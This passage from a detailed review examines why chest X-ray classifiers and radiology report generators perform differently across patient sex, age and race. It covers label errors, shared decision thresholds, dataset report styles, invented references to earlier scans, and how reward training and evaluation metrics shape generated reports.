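| Supervised network | 7.1 | 5.4 | 24% |
| RadDino | 8.5 | 6.8 | 19% |
| Google CXR Foundation | 6.6 | 5.4 | 18% |

The gap between women and men started at only 1.5 to 2 points and shrank by an average of 26%. The gap between patients aged 18 to 40 and those over 80 shrank most, by 35% to 46%. This fits the audits of report text, which found the clearest differences in label quality between age groups.

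The race result is harder to explain that way, since Zhang and colleagues found no significant difference in label accuracy between ethnic groups. Errors in the negative labels, which they did not audit, could explain it. Or the new labels may have lowered the false-positive rate for everyone. If the rates fell from 27% and 20% to 20% and 15%, the gap would shrink from 7 percentage points to 5, but the first group's rate would still be about a third higher.

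New training labels can also change the gap by shifting a classifier's scores relative to the threshold. Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026), in *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*, tested 117 chest X-ray classifiers for 13 conditions in both MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert. No classifier had a significant race difference in AUROC within either hospital, but the false-positive rate at a shared threshold differed significantly in 107 classifiers at one hospital and 54 at the other. So a narrower gap in false-positive rates is weak evidence that a model has become better at distinguishing sick patients from healthy ones in the group where it had performed worse.

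Khosravi and colleagues do not specify which labels they used for testing. If they changed the test labels along with the training labels, the improvement may have come mostly from the measurement rather than from a change in how the classifiers treated patients. They also did not check either set of labels against the images. Their result makes it plausible that the labeller causes part of the published gaps, but it cannot show how large that part is. Most of the race gap remained.

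### What an audit of the text cannot find

A better labeller can correct only the errors made in extracting labels from reports. Suppose radiologists mention a slightly enlarged heart in a 40-year-old but leave it out for an 85-year-old, in whom they expect it. The older patient's Cardiomegaly label is then blank, and a radiologist who checks the label against the report will agree with it. The same would happen if radiologists overlooked a disease more often in women than in men. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this limit, and Bernhardt and colleagues argue that new labels may be the only effective remedy when one group's disease is systematically missed. Those labels would have to come from the images or from later clinical evidence, since the reports contain the same omissions.

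Zhang and colleagues tried using hospital records instead, comparing the classifier's predictions for 42,877 MIMIC-CXR images with whether the patient survived the hospital stay and how long it lasted. Among patients with the same predicted chance of a normal X-ray, outcomes differed somewhat by age, which could mean that the labels have a different meaning for the old and the young. But outcomes are a poor substitute for a diagnosis, since a short stay can end in death or a move to a nursing home. Only 18% of the images from patients over 80 had a No Finding label, compared with 46% at ages 18 to 40, yet stays of under ten days were slightly more common in the older group (71% versus 69%).

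Image readings are more direct, but expensive. *Reliable fairness auditing with semi-supervised inference* (2025) presents a method for estimating performance gaps between groups from a small number of readings. It applies the method to a cardiomegaly classifier on CheXpert, with 500 images labelled by radiologists and 64,740 without such labels. The method makes the estimates more precise by using the classifier's scores and the patients' ages for the unlabelled images. It reduced the variance of the estimated difference in sensitivity between women and men by 61%, about as much as having two and a half times as many image readings would. The audit found no sign of a sex difference in the false-positive rate, but a possible one in sensitivity.

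## Does unequal representation make models worse for the smaller group?

It can, if the group is small enough. Image classifiers trained on three times as many X-rays of men as of women are worse at detecting disease in women, and the same happens to men when they are the minority. But women make up 41% of the images in CheXpert and 48% in MIMIC-CXR, and group size explains little of the gaps that researchers have measured with these datasets. One of the largest gaps is between two age groups of nearly equal size. Many gaps probably arise because developers use one decision threshold for every patient, although disease is more common in some groups than others. Almost all of this evidence comes from classifiers, not report generators.

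### Experiments that change the share of women

Larrazabal, Nieto and colleagues (2020), in *Gender imbalance in medical imaging datasets produces biased classifiers for computer-aided diagnosis*, trained classifiers for 14 diseases on ChestX-ray14 images. They set the share of women at 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% and kept the number of images and the number of cases of each disease the same, so any change in the results should come from the ratio of women to men. They ran the experiment on 20 random splits of the data and measured AUROC separately for women and men.

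Classifiers trained on one sex did worse on the other. The same happened with two other kinds of neural network, and on CheXpert. When one sex made up only 25% of the training images, the average AUROC for that sex was still significantly lower than with an even split. But for each sex, training on an even split worked about as well as training on that sex alone.

A group therefore seems to need enough images, but not a majority. Replacing half of the women's images with men's did not measurably worsen the classifier's performance on women, which means it learned much about disease in women from X-rays of men. The shares of women in MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert are between 25%, where Larrazabal and colleagues found harm, and 50%, where they found none. They tested no shares in between, so it is unclear whether 41% is low enough to harm performance on women. The result for a 0% share is more worrying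 for children, who are almost absent from both datasets and whose chests probably differ from men's at least as much as women's do.

The 20 splits draw on the same pool of images, so the p-values overstate how certain the differences are. The agreement across two datasets and three kinds of network is better evidence that the differences are real.

Singla, Koos and colleagues (2025), in *Multi Anatomy X-Ray Foundation Model*, ran a similar test on CheXpert with newer models. They left four encoders (networks that turn an image into a list of numbers) unchanged and trained only a small disease classifier on top, using images of women, men or both. The table shows whether the training group made a significant difference to the results.

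| Encoder | Images used to train the encoder | Tested on women | Tested on men |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | Ordinary photographs | No | No |
| RadDino | Chest X-rays | Yes | Yes |
| CXR-0 | Chest X-rays | Yes | No |
| XR-0 | X-rays of the whole body | Yes | No |

DINOv2 was the least affected, but it also had the lowest median score. These results are much weaker evidence than the earlier experiment. Singla and colleagues trained one classifier for each setting, scored it on 200 resamples of a small test set, and compared the resamples with a significance test. With enough resamples, almost any difference, however small, will be statistically significant on that test.

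### Whose disease do classifiers miss?

Developers normally train on whatever mix of patients a dataset contains. Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021) did this in *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, using MIMIC-CXR, CheXpert, ChestX-ray14 and all three combined (707,626 images). They measured underdiagnosis, the share of sick patients the classifier labels No Finding.

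In MIMIC-CXR, underdiagnosis was more common in women, Black and Hispanic patients, patients under 20 (nearly all 18 or 19, since the dataset includes no children) and patients with Medicaid, the US public insurance for people with low incomes. It was often even more common in patients who belonged to two of these groups. For example, the classifier missed disease more often in Hispanic women than in white women.

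These gaps are too large to be due to chance. Lotfinia and colleagues later calculated that the highest and lowest underdiagnosis rates among groups defined by race and sex in MIMIC-CXR were 12.2 percentage points apart. Chance alone would produce a difference of about 1.7 points, or 3.6 after correcting for patients with several images.

But the affected groups are not always the smaller ones. In ChestX-ray14, the classifier missed disease more often in men, who supply 56% of the images, and in patients over 80, although the estimate for that age group comes from very few images. ChestX-ray14 differs from CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR in several ways, including its labels and its patients. Its images come from the National Institutes of Health, which admits only patients who have an illness it is studying.

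Group size also doesn't explain a large gap in CheXzero, a model that Yang, Liu and colleagues tested in *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*. CheXzero learned from MIMIC-CXR images and reports without disease labels. It detects pneumonia by checking whether an image matches "The patient has pneumonia" better than "The patient has no pneumonia". In MIMIC-CXR, its underdiagnosis rate was about 20 percentage points higher in women aged 18 to 40 than in women over 80, although the dataset has similar numbers of images of the two groups (25,350 and 29,209). CheXzero had probably seen most of these images in training, which makes a shortage of examples an even less likely cause.

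Yang and colleagues also compared CheXzero with three radiologists on 666 CheXpert images that other radiologists had labelled. CheXzero was about as accurate as the three radiologists or more accurate, with an AUROC of 0.938 for pleural effusion and 0.919 for lung opacity. But for all three conditions in the main comparison, its rate of missed cases varied more by sex, age and race than the radiologists' did.

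The paper reports p-values as small as 10⁻²⁰⁶ for this comparison. P-values this small can only come from comparing many resamples of the same images, as in the study by Singla and colleagues. If the test set has the same racial mix as the rest of CheXpert, it contains only about 36 images of Black patients, and fewer with any one disease. The comparison by race is therefore weak evidence of how large the gap is.

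PadChest, the Spanish collection, made it possible to test more conditions. Of the 48 findings that CheXzero detected reasonably well, 31 had rates of missed cases that differed by more than 5 percentage points between women and men, and 45 had rates that differed by more than 20 points between patients aged 18 to 40 and those over 80. Women account for about half of the images in both PadChest and MIMIC-CXR, so the sex gaps can't come from a shortage of women. Some of the extreme values are probably noise. For example, the age gap for tracheostomy tubes was 100 points because the model missed every case in one group and none in the other, but only 163 images showed such a tube.

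### When the largest group does not score best

Rafferty and Rajan also trained a classifier on each of three datasets and compared the results by sex and age. They used only PA views and six labels. Each cell gives the group's share of the images, followed by the classifier's average AUROC for that group.

| Group | CheXpert | ChestX-ray14 | PadChest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 34% / 0.80 | 45% / 0.90 | 53% / 0.91 |
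| Men | 66% / 0.85 | 55% / 0.93 | 47% / 0.96 |
| Under 40 | 19% / 0.60 | 32% / 0.85 | 6% / 0.68 |
| 40 to 64 | 49% / 0.88 | 56% / 0.94 | 31% / 0.97 |
| 65 and over | 32% / 0.75 | 12% / 0.61 | 63% / 0.82 |

Rafferty and Rajan's conclusion that models consistently score higher on the best-represented groups holds for CheXpert and ChestX-ray14, but not for PadChest. Women are the majority in PadChest, yet models score lower on them than on men. Models also score much lower on patients aged 65 and over than on a group half that size.

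The AUROCs are also imprecise. Each is an equally weighted average over six labels, including pneumothorax, and only 48 images in the PadChest sample have that label. A tenth of the sample went into the test set, so the groups share about five pneumothorax images there.

Lotfinia and colleagues used test sets 8 to 20 times as large and found no significant sex difference in AUROC for any condition in CheXpert or ChestX-ray14. In PadChest, 8 of 54 classifiers had a significant difference. Seven of the eight detect cardiomegaly, and all seven scored higher for women. The advantage for men in the table may therefore come from Rafferty and Rajan's sample or training method. The age differences are more credible, since Lotfinia and colleagues found significant AUROC differences between age groups in 64 of 117 classifiers. Older patients often have several diseases at once, and more training images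 don't make such X-rays easier to read.

### Why one threshold can miss more disease in the young

Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues used a single threshold for all patients, as most developers do, to decide which scores count as positive. If disease is more common in one group than another, a single threshold can produce a gap between them even when the classifier distinguishes sick patients from healthy ones equally well in both.

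Suppose a classifier for No Finding can tell roughly how old a patient is, as chest X-ray classifiers can. The best estimate it can make is

odds of No Finding = odds in the patient's age group × strength of the evidence in the image

In MIMIC-CXR, 63% of images from patients aged 18 to 40 have the No Finding label, compared with 23% of images from patients over 80. The odds of No Finding before looking at any detail in the image are therefore 1.7 (0.63 ÷ 0.37) for the younger group and 0.3 (0.23 ÷ 0.77) for the older one. At a probability threshold of 50%, the classifier labels an older patient healthy only when the image favours "healthy" by more than 3.3 to 1, but labels a younger patient healthy even when the image slightly favours disease.

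The next table shows this for a hypothetical classifier with an AUROC of 0.85 in both groups. The calculation assumes that the evidence follows bell curves of equal width for sick and healthy patients.

| Threshold | Age group | Sick patients called healthy | Healthy patients called sick | Share of "healthy" results that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared | 18–40 | 36% | 14% | 19% |
| Shared | Over 80 | 6% | 54% | 30% |
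| Separate | 18–40 | 23% | 23% | 15% |
| Separate | Over 80 | 23% | 23% | 50% |

With the shared threshold, the classifier misses far more disease in young patients than in older ones and raises fewer false alarms, but it is still more reliable when it calls a young patient healthy than when it calls an older one healthy. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues found all three patterns in the real data. They interpreted more missed disease together with fewer false alarms as a sign that the classifiers selectively underdiagnose under-served patients, but a shared threshold would also produce this combination.

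Separate thresholds could equalise both error rates in this example, but half of the older patients classified as healthy would then be ill. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues cite the general result that when disease is more common in one group, only a perfect classifier can have the same values in both groups for all three columns.

### Testing the threshold explanation

Earlier studies, each of a single model, had found similar AUROCs but different error rates across racial groups. Lotfinia and colleagues tested whether this pattern holds more generally. They trained a simple classifier for each condition on top of each of nine public encoders, for a total of 117 classifiers. For each classifier, they chose the threshold that detected 80% of the positive cases in a validation set and applied it to every patient at every hospital.

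Within each hospital, they compared the racial groups with the highest and lowest values. This difference is never negative and is rarely zero, even if the model works equally well for everyone. To find out how large it would be by chance, they redrew the test patients 1,000 times, keeping all of each patient's images together, and calculated

chance difference = largest (m* − m) − smallest (m* − m)

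Here m is a group's value in the real test set, and m* is its value in the redrawn test set. A difference counted as significant if few of the 1,000 chance differences were as large, after a correction for testing many classifiers.

| Difference between racial groups | MIMIC-CXR | CheXpert |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC, median | 0.060 | 0.034 |
| AUROC, expected by chance | 0.046 | 0.033 |
| AUROC, significant in | 0 of 117 | 0 of 117 |
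| False-positive rate, median | 11.8 points | 5.9 points |
| False-positive rate, expected by chance | 3.8 points | 2.9 points |
| False-positive rate, significant in | 107 of 117 | 54 of 117 |

Treating images from the same patient as independent can produce spurious racial differences. When Lotfinia and colleagues assigned race to patients at random, 52% of the tests on false-positive rates were significant if they treated every image as independent, compared with 5% if they kept each patient's images together. Combining the hospitals also gave misleading results. Across all patients, 40 of the 117 classifiers had a significant racial difference in AUROC, but none did within either hospital.

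A group with fewer false positives, which in these tests are false alarms for a disease, is not necessarily better off, because classifiers may also miss more disease in that group. In MIMIC-CXR, the group with the fewest false alarms also had the most missed disease in 60 of the 117 classifiers, about twice as many as expected by chance. Among patients under 40, the median classifier raised false alarms on 13% of images of Hispanic patients without the disease and 28% of images of white patients without it. It detected the disease in 50% of Hispanic cases and 70% of white cases. Lower scores overall for one group would produce this pattern.

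The study does not rule out other causes, though. No racial difference in sensitivity was significant in either hospital, probably in part because there are far fewer images with a disease than without it. In MIMIC-CXR, a difference in AUROC typically had to be about 0.08 to be significant. The classifiers could therefore be moderately worse at recognising disease in one racial group without this test detecting it.

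### View, type of disease and labels

Groups also differ in how they are X-rayed. If one group has more bedside AP images, a classifier's scores may shift because of the machine or the patient's position. Lotfinia and colleagues cite Lotter (2024), who narrowed a racial gap in underdiagnosis by setting a separate threshold for each view. But view and age don't fully explain the racial differences. When Lotfinia and colleagues compared patients at the same hospital, the false-positive rate differed significantly by race in 114 of the 117 classifiers. When they also matched patients by age band and view, it still differed significantly in 88.

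A classifier's detection rate can also differ between groups because they have different mixes of disease. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues found that the patients their classifier missed were more likely than other sick patients to have a lung lesion and less likely to have a pleural effusion. Suppose a classifier detects 90% of effusions and 50% of lesions in each of two groups. If effusions make up 80% of the disease in the first group and 50% in the second, and lesions make up the rest, it will detect 82% of cases in the first group and 70% in the second.

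Differences in severity could also make a model look worse for one group, because a small effusion is harder to see than a large one. A group whose doctors order X-rays earlier in an illness would have milder cases, and a classifier would miss more of them. The labels record only whether a disease is present, so these studies can't show whether the model is worse for a group or the group has milder disease.

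Label errors can also create or widen a gap. When Khosravi and colleagues used newer labels, the racial gap shrank by about a fifth. Several of these causes probably operate at once, and none of them depends on how many images a group has.

### Remedies

Separate thresholds for each group are the most obvious remedy. Lotfinia and colleagues recommend that developers examine each group's threshold before retraining a model, but they did not test whether changing it works. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues are much more sceptical, because the hospital would need to know each patient's group, and race in particular has no clear boundaries. Each added characteristic also multiplies the number of thresholds, until some groups are too small to set one reliably. If the classifier ranks patients less well in one group, the only way to equalise both error rates may be to deliberately make its decisions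 worse in another.

Rebalancing changes the training data so that each group appears equally often. Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues compared nine methods for making chest X-ray classifiers fairer. The methods designed to raise the worst-off group's score did no better than simple rebalancing.

Other methods penalise differences between groups during training. The penalty falls whenever the gap shrinks, even if the model gets worse for both groups. For example, if a classifier makes errors on 10% of one group and 15% of another, raising both to 18% removes the gap. Zhang and colleagues found a similar effect. The methods that equalised results between groups did so by making them worse for every group.

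Lotfinia and colleagues also tried rebalancing by race when training the encoders, using 5,576 MIMIC-CXR images from each of five racial categories. The median difference in false-positive rates was 9.6 points, compared with 8.9 for encoders trained on the original mix and 9.3 for an untrained encoder with random weights. However, they trained the final classifiers on the unbalanced data in every case, so the experiment is only weak evidence about rebalancing the whole training process.

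A developer can also add synthetic images of the smaller group. ChexGen (2025) is a model that creates chest X-rays from text descriptions, and its paper reports that its synthetic patients helped to detect and reduce demographic bias in classifiers. Such images can even out the counts, but the model that makes them has to learn what a rare group looks like from the same limited number of real patients.

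Models such as CheXzero compare images with sentences. Yang and colleagues tried adding the patient's demographic group to the sentence, as in "The female patient has pneumonia". This narrowed the gaps between groups for lung opacity and No Finding but not for pneumonia.

### How far do these results apply to report generators?

A report generator also has to recognise disease in an image, so a severe shortage of one group in the training data should make it less accurate for that group, much as it does a classifier. Larrazabal and colleagues' result is therefore a good reason to expect poor reports on children from a generator trained only on MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert, but a much weaker reason to expect worse reports on women.

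The threshold problem probably also affects report generators, although they have no explicit threshold. A model that always writes the most probable sentence will tend to write "no acute abnormality" for a borderline image of a young patient, because most reports on young patients contain a similar sentence. It may mention disease in an equally ambiguous image of an 85-year-old. Developers can adjust a classifier's threshold for each condition, but to correct a generator they would have to change its training or the way it selects words.

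Lotfinia and colleagues' encoders offer some indirect evidence on training with reports, because some of them were trained to match MIMIC-CXR images to their reports, as CheXzero was. In 54 comparisons, the racial gap in false-positive rates differed significantly between these encoders and those trained in other ways, and it was smaller for the report-trained encoders in 51 of them. But the gap was still significant in 125 of the 130 classifiers built on report-trained encoders. Deleting words for race, sex and age from the reports before training made no significant difference, so the gap does not seem to depend on those words.

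Any advantage from training on reports may also disappear at other hospitals. Yang and colleagues compared CheXzero with an ordinary classifier of similar accuracy. CheXzero had smaller gaps between groups on the MIMIC-CXR test set, but the ordinary classifier generally had smaller gaps on datasets from other hospitals.

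## What does a generator learn from the way reports are written?

A generator learns to imitate the radiologists who wrote its training reports, and some of what they write does not come from the current image. About three-quarters of MIMIC-CXR reports contain a word such as "unchanged" or "prior". Models that receive only the current image learn to use these words and invent comparisons with earlier scans. Some newer models also receive the earlier scan and report, but even with these, GPT-5 and MedGemma score hardly better than a program that copies the earlier report. Training a model on the score of its whole report helps, although the model may partly be learning the scoring formula.

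### Four styles of report

| | MIMIC-CXR | CheXpert Plus | IU X-ray | ReXGradient-160K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reports with findings | About two-thirds | 25% | 84% | All |
| Reports with an impression | 83% | Nearly all | 94% | All |
| Average findings | No figure | 102 tokens | No figure | 32 tokens |
| Average impression | About 42 tokens | 71 tokens | No figure | 11 tokens |
| Normal | 33% of frontal images | 9% of frontal images | 41% of reports | No figure |
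| Names and dates | Three underscores | Invented replacements | Removed | Names replaced, dates shifted |

Most of the section counts for MIMIC-CXR and IU X-ray come from *Overview of the First Shared Task on Clinical Text Generation* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2024), which describes the report-writing competition RRG24. Every ReXGradient report has all the sections because Zhang and colleagues dropped reports that were missing one. The lengths are only roughly comparable because Chambon and colleagues counted word pieces with the tokeniser of the language model BERT, while Zhang and colleagues do not name their tokeniser. However, a difference in tokenisers is unlikely to explain a threefold difference in the length of the findings sections.

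The shares of normal images are the shares labelled No Finding in *Recalibration of deep learning models for abnormality detection in smartphone-captured chest radiograph*, a paper on image classifiers. These labels are often wrong, but the same labeller produced them for both hospitals, so its errors are unlikely to explain a fourfold difference. A generator trained on the Boston data therefore learns from a much larger share of normal reports than one trained on the Stanford data.

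Here is how one imaginary patient, with a small effusion and a slightly enlarged heart, might appear in each collection:

Example reports from four datasets all describe an enlarged heart and a small left pleural effusion, but they are written differently. The MIMIC-CXR example makes a comparison with "the study of ___", describes the effusion as unchanged, rules out pneumothorax, and gives the impression "No significant interval change." The CheXpert Plus example has only a numbered impression, which describes "stable cardiomegaly" on a single frontal view and an opacity next to the effusion that "may represent atelectasis versus consolidation." The IU X-ray and ReXGradient examples make no comparison with an earlier study, and their impressions mention only the effusion. The IU X-ray findings are mostly full sentences and also rule out pneumothorax, while the ReXGradient findings are just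 "Mild cardiomegaly. Small left effusion."

A developer who pools the collections gets a different mix of hospitals for the findings than for the impressions. In the RRG24 training data, which also included two Spanish collections, Stanford supplied half of the impressions but only 13% of the findings. When Liu and colleagues trained UniRG-CXR, they kept reports that had only one of the two sections and changed the instruction to match the sections available.

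Sometimes a section is present but its heading is missing. *ReXrank* (2024), the paper on the leaderboard, describes finding MIMIC-CXR's sections by keyword, which can fail when a radiologist uses an unusual heading or none. The test data also differ from the training data. *RadEval* counts 3,269 studies in MIMIC-CXR's official test split, of which 2,347 have findings and 2,224 (68%) have an impression, compared with 83% with an impression in the whole dataset. *RadEval* leaves out any report that lacks either section, so its scores cover a narrower set of reports than the models trained on.

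### What replaces names and dates

Johnson and colleagues replaced each personal detail in the MIMIC-CXR reports with three underscores. The 2,238 reports they checked by hand averaged 145 words, of which 4.4 were personal details. Unless the developer removes the underscores, a generator can learn to write them as if they were a word, most often where a radiologist would give the date of an earlier scan.

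Stanford replaced 853,878 identifying details with invented ones, including 538,160 dates and 57,274 names of healthcare workers. This keeps the sentences natural, but a generator trained on them can write a believable, made-up date or doctor's name. A reader would more easily notice a blank marked by three underscores. The replacements can also contradict other data. In one Stanford example that Liu and colleagues print, the model's input gives the patient's age as 89 in one place and 92 in another, probably because 92 was invented.

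### Comparisons with scans the model never received

Radiologists in Boston could compare each image with earlier ones, and their reports often mention these comparisons. Ramesh, Chi and Rajpurkar (2022), in *Improving Radiology Report Generation Systems by Removing Hallucinated References to Non-existent Priors*, searched MIMIC-CXR for 18 keywords that suggest a comparison and found at least one in 173,822 reports (76%). "Unchanged" appears in 29% of reports, "prior" in 25% and "stable" in 19%. The 76% figure is somewhat too high because the most common keyword, "change", also matches phrases such as "degenerative changes in the spine".

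A model that receives only one image can learn to write as if it were comparing that image with an earlier one. If "unchanged" often follows "The heart size is" in its training reports, the model can lower its training error by giving "unchanged" a high probability there. Ramesh and colleagues show that three earlier generators wrote such comparisons. One of them, R2Gen, described the outline of the heart as "stable" without any earlier scan.

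The word "unchanged" can mislead a doctor because it implies that the patient is not getting worse, and the model has no evidence for that. Without an earlier report, the doctor also can't tell whether an "unchanged" heart is normal or enlarged.

### CXR-PRO and later clean-ups

Ramesh and colleagues tried to solve the problem by editing the training reports. They corrected 103 reports by hand and used about four-fifths of them to train a small language model, GILBERT, to label each word as keep or delete. On the remaining reports, GILBERT's deletions matched the hand edits with an F1 of 0.84. Rewriting sentences with GPT-3 reached only 0.56 and would have cost an estimated $16,560 for the whole dataset, even with a filter to select only the relevant sentences.

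Ramesh, Chi and Rajpurkar (2022) published the result as *CXR-PRO*, which contains only impressions. It has 374,139 reports, more than the number of studies in MIMIC-CXR, so it apparently repeats a study's report for each image. The number of keywords fell by 68%, from 259,376 to 82,074. About a third of the remaining keywords are "change", which is often harmless.

Deletion leaves some sentences without a verb, such as "The cardiomediastinal and hilar contours." It can also remove important context. One original report said that a mass might reflect earlier radiation treatment but that cancer could have returned. GILBERT deleted the harmless explanation and kept the suspicion of cancer. For the test set, a radiologist and two medical students made the edits instead, and they could look for the missing information. Where a report had "heart size is stable", they were told to describe the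 heart as it is now.

Ramesh and colleagues tested the edited data by retraining a model that selects existing reports or sentences to match an image. Its best BERTScore, a measure of similarity in meaning, rose from 0.229 to 0.235. This is a relative improvement of 2.57%, though they call it absolute. They had also removed comparisons from the test reports, so a model that no longer writes comparisons would score higher even if it recognised disease no better. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the training text causes the invented comparisons, but it only weakly supports the claim that removing them makes a model more accurate.

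*ReXPref-Prior* (Banerjee, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-4 to remove comparisons with earlier scans from findings as well as impressions. "Cardiac silhouette is again enlarged" became "Cardiac silhouette is enlarged", while "Cardiac silhouette is unchanged" was deleted. Sentences that mention an earlier scan became about 2.5 times less common. A developer can train a model on the pairs of original and edited sentences to prefer the version without the comparison. But each deleted sentence about the heart adds another omission to the training text.

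### Giving the model the earlier scan

A more natural remedy is to give the model the information the radiologist had. UniRG-CXR can receive the most recent earlier frontal image and its report, along with the indication and the comparison section. These give the model a basis for writing "unchanged". This approach requires knowing the order of a patient's studies. MIMIC-CXR and ReXGradient preserve that order by shifting all of a patient's dates by the same amount, and CheXpert Plus numbers each patient's studies. IU X-ray has only one report per patient, so it cannot supply an earlier scan.

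The ReXrank leaderboard gives models only partial information about earlier scans. According to Liu and colleagues, a model receives the current image, the indication and the comparison section, which may reveal that an earlier scan exists but not what it looked like. A model can use the comparison section to learn when radiologists write "unchanged", but it has no way to determine whether anything changed.

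Liu and colleagues also used the MIMIC-CXR test set to test models that receive the patient's earlier image and report. They included a baseline that ignores the new image and repeats the patient's previous report. The scores are 1/RadCliQ, so higher is better.

| Examination | UniRG-CXR | MAIRA-2 | GPT-5 | MedGemma | Copy of previous report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1.23 | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.74 | – |
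| Second | 1.36 | 1.12 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| Third | 1.34 | 1.04 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Fourth | 1.35 | 1.15 | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.87 |
| Fifth or later | 1.39 | 1.10 | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.90 |

GPT-5 and MedGemma beat copying the patient's earlier report by at most 0.09, and often by much less. Liu and colleagues take this as a sign that the models use the earlier report as a shortcut. They may be right, but RadCliQ also narrows the gap, because a copied report already has the hospital's phrasing and the patient's long-standing conditions, and both improve its score. GPT-5, a general-purpose model, probably loses points for describing the same findings in other words.

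Copying the old report scores fairly well even when it is clearly wrong. Liu and colleagues used GPT-5 to sort the reference reports by what had happened to the patient. Copying scored 0.93 when nothing had changed, and still scored 0.78 when there was a new finding that the old report could not have mentioned.

UniRG-CXR scores much higher than copying the old report in every category, so it must do more than repeat that report. But it scores lower on first examinations, where it has only the image and the context to work from. Its score is lower still, at 1.19, when a disease has improved. An average over all examinations is therefore a poor guide to how well a model will do on a patient who is new to the hospital. The average can also favour groups of patients who have more repeat X-rays.

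### Why likely words favour normal reports

In next-word training, the error for one report is

loss = −[log p(word 1 | image) + log p(word 2 | image, word 1) + …]

The training loss gives every word equal weight, whether it is "the" or "fracture". Suppose that each report contains 60 words of standard phrasing, and that one report in 100 also names a rare finding in one word. Raising the probability of each standard word from 0.90 to 0.92 lowers the average loss per report by 60 × ln(0.92 ÷ 0.90), or 1.3. Raising the probability of the rare word from 0.1 to 0.8 lowers it by ln(8) ÷ 100, or 0.02. The small improvement in phrasing therefore lowers the loss about 60 times as much as learning to recognise the rare finding.

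The real data have the same imbalance. In CheXpert Plus, 25% of images have a negative label for pneumothorax and 9% a positive one, so "no pneumothorax" is the safer guess when the image is unclear. Chambon and colleagues warn that models can learn only a limited amount about fractures, lung lesions and the category Pleural Other because the dataset has so few examples of them. Pleural Other is positive on only 1.6% of images.

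Word-overlap scores, which are still in use, then reward the same phrases in testing. *CliQ-RRG* (2026), a generator paper, compares models on MIMIC-CXR and IU X-ray with BLEU, ROUGE and similar scores, alongside separate clinical scores. For R2GenRL, an older model in the comparison, BLEU-4, which counts matching runs of up to four words, is 0.113 on MIMIC-CXR and 0.177 on IU X-ray. The IU X-ray reports are probably easier to match because their wording varies less.

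However, next-word training does teach a model to recognise disease. Liu and colleagues compared several ways of training the same model on MIMIC-CXR. SembScore compares the labels of the generated and reference reports, and RadGraph-F1 compares the findings and body parts that a program called RadGraph extracts from them.

| Training | SembScore | RadGraph-F1 | 1/RadCliQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None on these reports | 0.242 | 0.102 | 0.625 |
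| Next words | 0.426 | 0.236 | 0.962 |
| Reward | 0.435 | 0.198 | 0.950 |
| Next words, then reward | 0.478 | 0.267 | 1.110 |

Next-word training alone gave most of the improvement, including on labels. Reward training alone did slightly better on labels but worse on RadGraph-F1. Liu and colleagues think this is because RadGraph is sensitive to exact wording. Combining the two did best, but the combination also had two more passes through the data, which may account for some of its lead.

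### Training on the score

In reward training, UniRG-CXR writes 16 reports for the same study, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. The reward in the first stage is

reward = 0.370 × BERTScore + 0.253 × SembScore + 0.377 × RadGraph-F1

SembScore penalizes a missed finding much more than next-word training does. If the reference report has two positive conditions and the generated report has only one of them, the score falls from 1 to about 0.71, assuming each positive condition counts as 1 and everything else as 0. One wrong word among 60 would barely change the next-word loss.

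The second stage uses a language model to count the errors in a report and adds 0.5 ÷ (errors + 1) to the reward. Correcting a report's only error raises the reward by 0.25, while going from four errors to three raises it by just 0.025. Reports on very sick patients are likely to contain several errors, so they may gain less from each correction. The method compares reports on the same study with each other, which may offset some of this difference.

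The first stage uses the weights of RadCliQ, the leaderboard's default score, so the model is trained on the formula that later ranks it. The winning team in RRG24, e-Health CSIRO, also used one of the competition's five scores, RadGraph, as its reward. It added a term that kept the model's word choice varied so that it would not settle on common phrases. The team beat second-placed MAIRA by 0.48 points on the average of the five scores. MAIRA was ahead on three of them, but e-Health CSIRO won because it led by 3.2 points on RadGraph. It also led by 36.9 to 35.2 on GREEN, which was not one of the five scores, so its model was probably somewhat better.

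The evidence for UniRG-CXR is similarly mixed. It improved on RaTEScore, which was not in its reward, and four radiologists who rated reports on Stanford images preferred it to the other models. But GPT-5 was close behind, with 2.58 errors per report compared with 2.49. The radiologists also rated GPT-5 above MedGemma and MedVersa, while its RadCliQ scores were worse than both models' on IU X-ray and a private US collection. The images differ, so these rankings don't directly contradict each other, but they suggest that good reports in an unfamiliar style score too low on RadCliQ, and that some of UniRG-CXR's large lead on that metric comes from matching the expected style.

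Reward training doesn't eliminate stock phrases either. In one example, UniRG-CXR ended a report with "No pneumothorax", which a radiologist marked as a clinically significant false statement. It is also unclear whether rewards help with rare findings, because Liu and colleagues describe results for individual conditions only for common diseases.

### Do radiologists write differently about different patients?

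The dataset papers do not break down report length, detail or hedging by the patient's age, sex or race. Chambon and colleagues give the length of each section, Zhang and colleagues give average lengths for the training and test data, and Johnson and colleagues give one average length for a sample. Nobody can compare patient groups using the public release of IU X-ray, because it has no patient details.

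Report length probably differs by patient age, but the direction is hard to guess. Older patients have more findings to describe, but a radiologist can cover a long list of old findings with "no change". There is even less basis for guessing how length differs by sex or race.

CheXpert Plus would be a good dataset for checking whether radiologists express uncertainty differently for different groups of patients, since it has both reports and patient details. It also includes RadGraph labels for whether the radiologist described an observation as present, absent or uncertain. Overall, 9% of the observations in impressions are uncertain, compared with 7% in findings, and a researcher could calculate the same shares for women and men without labelling anything new. The comparison would have to match patients by view, disease and number of earlier scans, because all three affect how a radiologist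 writes. Without this comparison, researchers can't rule out that a gap between two groups in a generator's score comes partly from the style of their reference reports.

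## What do fairness scores for report generators measure?

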